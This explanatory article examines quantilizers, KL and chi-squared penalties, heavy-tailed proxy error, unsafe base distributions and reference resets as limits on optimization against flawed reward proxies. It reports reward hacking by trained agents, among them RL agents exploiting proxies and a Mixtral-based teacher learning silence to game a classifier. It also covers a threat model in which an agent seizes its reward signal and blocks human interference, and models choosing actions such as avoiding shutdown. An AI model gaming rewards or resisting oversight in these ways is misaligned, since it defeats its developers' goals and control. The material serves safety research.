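A state's visit ratio is how often the agent visits it divided by how often the reference policy does, with later visits counting for less. η is the largest average hidden penalty the reference policy could incur. If η is 0.05, for example, raising the largest visit ratio from 2 to 4 is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.1 to the average reward.

The best such policy may have to choose at random, as an ordinary quantilizer does. With standard discounting, it never needs to remember earlier states. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) gives a method for finding it exactly with linear programming. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so planning this way isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

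Kosoy's approach avoids the (1/q)ᵀ problem as long as harm depends only on which states the agent visits and how often. To cover the trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the file. With a million binary trades there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files, far too many for any algorithm that has to list the states.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that differs from true performance:

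- In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. Carey played the game by hand to produce 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay upright and travel forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and a player can raise it indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. True performance subtracts a penalty for time spent doing this. The demonstrations were 380 games from an existing collection of human play.

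Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate only the top fraction q, using several values of q. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy reward in all three environments. One parked on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, one leaned forward and fell over, and one trapped the ball. All three got high proxy rewards but low true performance, and the quantilizers outperformed them.

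The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilization was somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the reinforcement learning agents but not of imitation.

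Quantilization worked in Hopper because leaning forward went together with better performance in the human demonstrations, so selecting for the proxy also selected better attempts. Video Pinball should have been the most favourable case in theory, since it was the only environment where hidden benefits had a limit. But lowering q there didn't consistently raise even the proxy score, which suggests that the trained networks were poor approximations of a quantilizer. Selection also left the networks few examples to learn from, since the top tenth of the pinball collection is only 38 games. Carey notes that the theoretical guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer with access to the true base distribution, whereas these networks learned from a limited sample and imitated it imperfectly.

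## What does a KL penalty guarantee?

The KL penalty, the usual limit on optimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback, guarantees less than quantilization does. If very large proxy errors are exponentially rare, limiting KL divergence also limits how much the proxy can overestimate a policy's true value on average. If such errors are more common, a policy can have an enormous proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the base distribution, yet have no more true value than that distribution.

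### The policy that the penalty favours

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average proxy score − β × KL,

where KL is the divergence from the base distribution γ and β is the price of one nat. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Gao and colleagues' formula.) The best policy multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score r(a):

π*(a) = γ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

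where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/γ(a)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into the training objective, for any policy π, leaves

β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π*(a)].

The sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

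*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β treats the proxy as stronger evidence. This reading explains why the penalty is useful even with a perfect proxy. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text. But misleading evidence produces a misleading posterior, so the Bayesian reading gives no reason to expect the penalty to protect against the proxy's errors.

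Because the factor is exponential, the result is very sensitive to β. In the share-trading example, suppose all strategies score the same except the one-in-a-million strategy that crashes the market, which scores 1 point higher. The best policy then crashes the market 0.015% of the time with β = 0.2, 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

### What one nat allows

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The target then acts as a KL budget.

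Under a KL limit of one nat, a policy can raise the probability of the market-crashing strategy from one in a million to about 9.5%. The strategy becomes 95,000 times as likely, but the natural logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5. KL divergence weights this logarithm by the new probability, so the strategy adds 0.095 × 11.5, or about 1.09 nats. Every other strategy becomes slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.09 nats and brings the total to about one.

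A quantilizer with q = 1/e, which keeps the top 37% of the base distribution, is also one nat away from it. A KL budget limits only the average log of the probability ratio, but this quantilizer makes no action more than e times as likely as it is under the base distribution. It therefore crashes the market at most 2.7 times in a million.

Making the catastrophe rarer in the base distribution helps much less under a KL budget than under the quantilizer. If its base probability is one in a billion, a budget of one nat still allows a policy to choose it 5.9% of the time, while the quantilizer would choose it at most 2.7 times in a billion. For a one-in-a-million action, a KL budget would have to be about a millionth of a nat to guarantee the quantilizer's cap.

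A policy trained with a KL penalty may not use this freedom. The strategy reaches 9.5% only if it scores about 11.6β higher than the others. But designers can't rule this out without knowing how the proxy scores actions that the base distribution almost never produces.

A KL budget does give a useful guarantee when the proxy's errors are well behaved. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if proxy scores in the base distribution are bounded, or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score can rise only in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The same argument applies to the errors. If their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error can rise by at most

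σ√(2 × KL).

This is one standard deviation at half a nat and two at two nats.

### Heavy-tailed error

That guarantee fails when the proxy has heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues proved that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

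Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Scale up the probability of all scores above t until they have a total probability of c/t, for some constant c.
3. Scale down the probability of all other scores to compensate.

Every score above t is worth more than t, so these scores add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. If P(t) is the base probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

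(c/t) ln(1/P(t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. The policy gets enormous scores so rarely that it hardly differs from the base distribution, but those scores are large enough to keep its average high.

The table below compares a heavy-tailed distribution, where P(t) = 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, where P(t) = e⁻ᵗ. With c = 10, the average score rises by about 15 for the heavy-tailed distribution and 10 for the light-tailed one.

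| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The result also applies to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text. The policy can multiply each text's probability by a factor that depends only on the text's score.

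If true value is light-tailed, it can't rise much in these policies, because a second theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity returns to its base level as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call a huge proxy score with no gain in true value "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, because the policy in their theorem is no better than the base distribution but need not be much worse.

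Catastrophe is possible if harms are heavy-tailed too. Applying the same construction to harm instead of the proxy score gives policies with almost no KL divergence and arbitrarily large expected harm. A quantilizer rules this out because it bounds expected harm.

### Light-tailed, independent error

The theory is much more favourable when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true value of the best policy then grows without bound as β approaches zero. They assumed that true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, and that the proxy score, which is the sum of true value and error, has a continuous distribution.

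In the earlier model of regressional failure, for example, true value and error are independent and both standard normal. The exponential factor shifts the average of each from 0 to 1/β, so reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average true value from 2 to 10.

Kwa and colleagues found the same division under a different model of optimization, in which a system picks at random from all options that score above a hard threshold:

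- With independent heavy-tailed error, average true value returns to its base level as the threshold rises. The theorem requires a slightly stronger definition of heavy tails, and true value must have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.
- With independent error whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential, average true value grows without bound, provided that true value has no upper limit.

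The first result holds because a very high score usually comes from an extreme error alone, rather than from a large error combined with a large true value. The selected options then have ordinary true values.

A quantilizer also keeps the options above a cutoff, so heavy-tailed error can erase its gains if q is too small.

The paper checks these results by simulating best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 draws. When the error was normal, true value kept rising with n. When the error was heavy-tailed, true value usually rose at first, then began to fall after between a hundred and a thousand draws. With the most extreme error distribution tested, true value never rose noticeably.

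### How well the theorems fit real reward models

A language model can produce only finitely many texts of a given length, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They can still follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion.

The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random strings are a less realistic base distribution than a chatbot's output.

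Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the study also included a search for strings that Starling would rate highly. A policy that output the best string from this search 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base model but would score only about 0.02 higher on average. With heavy tails, the theorem allows enormous gains for very little divergence, so this result is fair evidence that these two models are light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

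Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety, because the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think a lack of independence is the most likely explanation for the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. For instance, features that earn an answer undeserved reward may also make it worse.

The result can fail even when the proxy's error depends on true value in a seemingly harmless way. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when true value is between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of true value. But raising the selection threshold from 1 to 4 lowers the average true value of the selected options from 0.74 to 0.32, because most options that score above 4 have true values between −1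 and 1 and large positive noise.

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but other policies also score highly, and training may not find the bad ones. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence will grow, in which case true value could improve. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, because it may lower the quality of ordinary answers to allow more extreme exploits.

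If rewards are bounded, a policy can't get an arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays near zero. But clipping rewards to bound them can introduce a new error. For example, actual trading profits are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Optimising a bounded proxy can also make outputs worse, even with a KL penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with one good output and many rare bad ones. Suppose the bad outputs together make up 1% of the base distribution and are worth −1, but the proxy scores them +1. The good output is worth 0, which the proxy scores correctly. The proxy's average error is only 0.02, so it looks accurate on typical outputs. With β = 1, the optimal policy under the penalised proxy produces bad outputs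 2.7% of the time, but with β = 0.2 this rises to 60%.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a stricter penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = Σ π(a) [π(a)/γ(a)] − 1.

(Their definition is half of this, which changes only the scale.) An action that has become 95,000 times as likely counts as 11.5 in the KL average but as 95,000 in this one.

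The quantilizer with q = 1/e has a KL divergence of one nat, an average ratio of 2.7 and a largest ratio of 2.7. Using each of these figures as a limit gives very different caps on the one-in-a-million action:

| Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Average density ratio of 2.7 | 0.13% |
| Largest density ratio of 2.7 | 0.00027% |

All three belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large ratios as a parameter called the order increases. KL divergence has order 1. Zhang and colleagues show that any Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits proxy inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

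For chi-squared divergence there is a short proof, which Bakshi and Bose (2026) give in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a paper on robots that plan with learned rewards. Let e(a) be the proxy's error on action a, with average ē and standard deviation σ in the base distribution. Moving from γ to π changes the average error by

Σ γ(a) [π(a)/γ(a) − 1] [e(a) − ē].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by σ√χ². The true gain is therefore at least the proxy gain minus σ√χ², whatever the shape of the error's tail, as long as σ is finite.

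In the heavy-tailed example above, σ is about 0.87, so at an average density ratio of 2.7 the error can rise by at most 1.1. The construction that raised the average by 15 now incurs a penalty of roughly 100t, which grows with the threshold instead of shrinking to zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to turn the correlation between proxy and true reward into a guarantee. If the correlation under the base policy is ρ, and each gain is in standard deviations, then

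true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²] / ρ.

A weaker correlation ρ requires a stronger penalty, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets the penalty's strength at the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed, choosing at random from the top half by proxy score guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations. Choosing from the top quarter guarantees 0.29, but choosing from the top tenth guarantees no gain.

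For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Like Kosoy's visit ratios, this penalty reflects where the actions lead.

The right limit depends on what designers know about the proxy's errors in the base distribution. If they know only an upper bound on the average overestimate, the quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. If they know only the standard deviation, Bakshi and Bose prove that a chi-squared penalty produces the best policy. A KL limit needs the strongest assumption, that extreme errors are exponentially rare.

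Huang and colleagues also give a guarantee for policies trained on a limited number of human comparisons. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization so that it penalizes both chi-squared and KL divergence. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the ideal policy under this penalty makes no action more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy, up to a constant factor. Under a KL penalty alone, the ratio can be as large as about exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, these limits are 11 and about 22,000, ignoring the constant factor.

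With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's true value falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's average density ratio. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard statistical model, implied rewards are bounded, and the system can represent the ideal policy. Given enough data, the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy the base distribution covers well, including the base distribution itself. Methods that use only a KL penalty need data covering every policy training might select.

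Their example has four actions. With 1,000 comparisons, the base distribution picks a familiar action worth 0.5 half the time. It picks each of two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 times. The rest of the time it picks the fourth action, which is worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare action appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then give the high score to the one worth 0.

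If it does, and β is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty takes the worthless rare action 96% of the time and has a true value of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the base distribution. The best policy under Huang and colleagues' penalty takes that action 0.5% of the time and has a true value of nearly 0.50. The best choice of β would raise the KL policy's true value to 0.47, but its shortfall would still shrink far more slowly than the other policy's as the number of comparisons grows.

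The stricter penalty also limits real improvements. If the reward model gave the high score to the right rare action, the KL policy would take that action 96% of the time and have a true value of 0.98. The policy under the stricter penalty would still take it only 0.5% of the time, for a true value of about 0.50.

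## What if the base distribution is unsafe or only imitated?

Quantilizers and divergence penalties limit how far an agent moves from its base distribution, so they give little protection if that distribution is already harmful. If 5% of the actions in the base distribution are disastrous, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose a disastrous one up to half the time. Designers need a base distribution they can trust, but they usually have only a model of one.

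### What could serve as a base distribution

Recorded human actions are the most direct choice of base distribution, but they cover only the situations that people happened to record. For any new situation, designers have to train a model on the recordings and use it as the base distribution.

A very accurate model of a person may leave a quantilizer little to choose from. If the model predicts that the person will take one particular action 99.9% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer takes any other action at most 1% of the time. A less accurate model spreads its probability over more actions, but some of those are actions the person would never take.

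A pretrained language model covers far more situations, but it learns from internet text, which includes stories about hostile machines and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from articles, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. Those documents described scenarios like the ones in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on textbook questions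 that had no matching documents.

Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model's inability to tell the options apart. Choosing between two written options is also different from acting. Even so, the results show that a pretrained model isn't a neutral starting point. If the base distribution picks the misaligned action 45% of the time, a quantilizer that keeps the top 45% or less could choose it every time. If the rate is 9%, a quantilizer that keeps the top half chooses it at most 18% of the time.

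Developers can also use a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after further training, but pretraining still influences its behaviour. Tice and colleagues compared models that had received identical further training and a prompt asking for good behaviour. The ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. A checkpoint that has been through reinforcement learning has also already moved toward some proxy. If that training made an exploit common, limiting how far the model can move from the checkpoint does little to discourage it.

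### Turning a generative model into a quantilizer

Conditioning a distribution on an event means keeping only the outcomes in which the event happens. Conditioning on an output scoring in the top tenth gives a 0.1-quantilizer.

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests an approximate way to do this with a language model. Designers ask the model how a good person would accomplish a task, then pick the best of n answers. This makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it was under the model alone. One commenter notes that if the training data include scores, designers can instead condition the model on a score in the top 5%.

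The prompt is a form of conditioning too. Suppose the designers ask for the plan of a good and extremely capable person, and only one text in 1,000 fits that description. The prompt alone could make some kinds of text 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary writing. Keeping the best of ten answers could multiply this by ten, so the bound on harm is 10,000 times the level in ordinary writing.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. A single answer is about as safe as the person the model imitates, and no more useful. With more draws, the model may imitate a better biologist than any alive today, but it may also imitate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Quantilizing also needs many draws, about 1,000 for only ten bits of optimization.

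A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers on tasks that need little filtering, when the training distribution is safe, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter thought training a second model on the filtered answers might avoid the extra computation for filtering, and worried more that the training distribution isn't safe. That seems the right priority, because no choice of q can repair a bad base distribution.

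### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit can fail even when the humans are entirely trustworthy and the only flaw is that the base distribution is an imitation of them.

Training the imitator β to match the trusted human policy τ makes KL(τ‖β) small, and the KL limit on the agent π makes KL(π‖β) small. Safety depends on KL(π‖τ), which can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

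Their example amounts to a coin that always lands tails and an imitator that gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from the coin to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, because it averages over the coin's outcomes, which are all tails. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the coin is infinite because it sometimes produces heads and the coin never does. If the agent were allowed one nat of divergence from the imitator, it could produce heads 30% of the time.

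### Why novel situations are the weak point

Cohen and colleagues examine whether better imitation would solve this by considering an ideal imitator. It starts with every computer program that might describe how the humans act and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. As it observes the humans, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them best. Its predictions are the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

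Their main theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. From then on, some policy earns nearly the maximum possible reward while staying within a modest KL divergence of the imitator. The limit on that divergence depends on how simply one can describe the event and the reward, and it doesn't depend on how safely the humans behaved. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that describes the humans. Write a second program that behaves identically until the new event happens and then pursues reward.
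2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code describes the event, the reward function and a target number that tells the program when its plan is good enough, plus a fixed amount for the search itself.
3. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Because the event has never happened before, both programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can have changed this ratio.
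4. The same holds for every program, so the imitator gives at least a 2^(−Δ) chance to the humans now starting to pursue reward. Switching to that behaviour costs the agent at most Δ bits of KL divergence.

The switch uses the agent's budget only once. If the imitator gives the switch a one-in-a-million chance, a budget of about 14 nats lets the agent make it certain, however long the new behaviour lasts. The agent can also save its budget by imitating the humans until a suitable event occurs. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranked complete futures would make the switch with a probability of at most one in 100,000, ten times the imitator's.

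The theorem is alarming only if achieving near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing humans from interfering.

More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened. But even after a trillion steps, step 10¹⁰⁰ is still to come, and it takes very little code to describe. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This overstates the practical problem somewhat, since that event may lie far beyond the agent's working life. But more ordinary surprises are common. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions missing from them.

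Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.1 lets an agent move ten percentage points of probability onto the highest-scoring plan, even if a perfect model of the humans gives that plan zero probability. A finite KL budget at least rules out any plan that has zero probability under the base distribution.

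### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The original Mixtral also served as the base distribution.

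The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty on each token (a word or part of a word), but it was either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong to let it learn. They then built a fixed KL budget into the agent, allowing it a total of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward.

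The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budgets on the first few empty lines. By then silence was the expected pattern, so continuing it used little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

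GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, the average divergence per token halved, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

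With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't check it against Mixtral's training data, and web text may contain many broken transcripts with empty lines.

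### How much the argument establishes

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour that people rarely show while diverging little from an imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether a simple policy can generally achieve near-maximal reward. Silence was an easy way to exploit one poor classifier, and it did no serious harm.

The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run exactly. Real language models may favour simple patterns in a similar way, but nobody has proved that they assign enough probability to a sudden pursuit of reward. As with the theorem on heavy-tailed error, training may not find the policy in question.

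The bound can also be loose. The target number in the second step depends on the probability of everything that has happened so far. If that history would take a trillion bits to encode, writing down the target would take about 50 bits, or 35 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a lifetime budget of 10 nats is unsafe. It is more worrying for a long-running agent whose budget grows with every action. A system that starts afresh with each short conversation has less chance to save up budget or carry out a long plan.

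### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy replaces the ideal imitator with a more pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a driver will brake with probability 70% and steer with probability 30%, while another predicts 50% for each. The imitator then brakes with probability 50% and steers with probability 30%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks the human what to do.

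If the set contains the true description of the human, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the human, so a limit on the first also limits the second. In the coin example, the coin never lands heads under one credible hypothesis, so the imitator gives heads zero probability and no finite KL limit allows it. The same property would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, since an action that is at most 1/q times as likely as under the imitator is also at most 1/q times as likely as under the human.

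The drawback is that a human has to be available to help. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the employee it was imitating. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in roughly 4% of the steps that included a client's request. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The theoretical limit on asking is far weaker. It bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking, and for this example it is about 10⁵⁰. An imitator that asked at every step would reach a sum of only 32,768. Designers can make the set more likely to contain the truth by admitting less credible hypotheses, but these disagree more, so the imitator asks more often.

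The guarantee also requires the initial hypotheses to include the true description of the human, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method well in a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe could occur, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also expect the method to limit performance, since it rules out radically inhuman behaviour, good or bad.

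### When the base distribution moves

Some developers replace the reference policy, from which the KL penalty measures distance, with the newest version of the model during training. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference every 400. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term can come to dominate training until the model barely changes, and resetting the reference lets the model keep improving.

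Each reset returns the penalty to zero. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show that if each stage of training reaches its best policy, k stages with penalty coefficient β lead to the same policy as a single run with coefficient β/k. This is because each stage multiplies an action's probability by another factor of exp(r/β).

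In the share-trading example, where the strategy that crashes the market scores 1 point higher than the others, β = 0.2 and a reset after each stage give these results:

| Stage | Chance of crashing the market | KL from latest reference | KL from original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The distances in the third column add up to less than 3 nats, but the final policy is almost 14 nats from where it started. A developer who checked only the distance from the latest reference would miss most of the change.

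Repeated quantilization can add up to strong optimization. If designers keep the top half of a model's outputs, train a new model on them, and do this ten times, they get the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed a similar process, feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for a fairly good biologist gradually rises. The post's author replied that a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system.

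Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, present the lack of a lasting limit as an advantage. A strong penalty with a fixed reference keeps the model near its starting point. A weak one allows more improvement, but early training can make the best answers so rare that progress stalls. They prove that, for a simplified class of models, using a strong penalty and repeatedly resetting the reference avoids the stall and still reaches the highest possible reward. This is useful if the reward is accurate, but if it is a flawed proxy, the penalty should have kept the model from maximizing it.

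DeepSeek took less risk than the number of resets suggests, because R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules, such as checking the answer to a maths problem. The company avoided learned reward models for this training because it had found them easy to exploit.

Resets can improve true performance. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarize forum posts, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true objective. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 62% of summaries scored higher than the reference summaries on this separate model with a fixed KL penalty, and 78% did with resets. Resets also improved two of the other three models, and the third was about the same. Scores on the separate model were higher with resets even when the proxy reward was similar, which the formula for the best policy can't explain. They think long training between resets leads to regions where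 small changes to the model matter less and the proxy reward model is more accurate. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for two.

These results concern average quality, and a model can improve on average while a rare catastrophe becomes more likely. Developers who want the original guarantee can still reset the reference if they also limit the total distance from the original base distribution.

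## Have KL penalties and early stopping worked in experiments?

KL penalties and early stopping usually delay the decline in true performance, and models trained with either method often end up better than models trained with no limit. The methods do less to raise the best true performance training can reach. In most of the successful experiments, the researchers also had some measure of true performance and could use it to set the limit's strength.

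### The 2022 scaling laws

Many later studies take their design from Gao and colleagues, who used a gold reward model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The main runs had no KL penalty.

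For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the formula given earlier, R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β reflects the damage from overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the formula was

R = d(α − β ln d).

This curve declines more gently than the best-of-n curve. It peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = α/β, at e (about 2.7) times the value of d at the peak. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak value of d.

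The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results of a run with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

Where the gold reward peaked depended more on the proxy than on the model being trained. Both the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it mattered. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at any size. Beyond that, more data led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

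### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning runs with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the model settle at some distance from its starting point, so the researchers call its effect on the gold reward "akin to early stopping".

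Suppose the gold reward peaks at a KL distance of 9 nats. A developer can get the peak reward by stopping an unpenalized run at 9 nats or by using a penalty that makes the model settle there. If the penalty is weaker and the model settles at 25 nats, the developer overshoots the peak just as if the unpenalized run had continued to 25.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This agrees with the theory, since the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy score possible at its KL divergence. But the gold reward didn't rise with it, so the extra proxy score was all error in the proxy.

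The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm also had a built-in penalty that kept each version of the model close to a recent version. This built-in penalty slowed the growth in KL divergence and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though the researchers couldn't explain why.

In later summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, resetting the reference model achieved a higher true score than a fixed KL penalty did at any strength they tried. The equivalence that Gao and colleagues found therefore describes one training setup, and a different way of training can reach a better policy at a similar KL distance.

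### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

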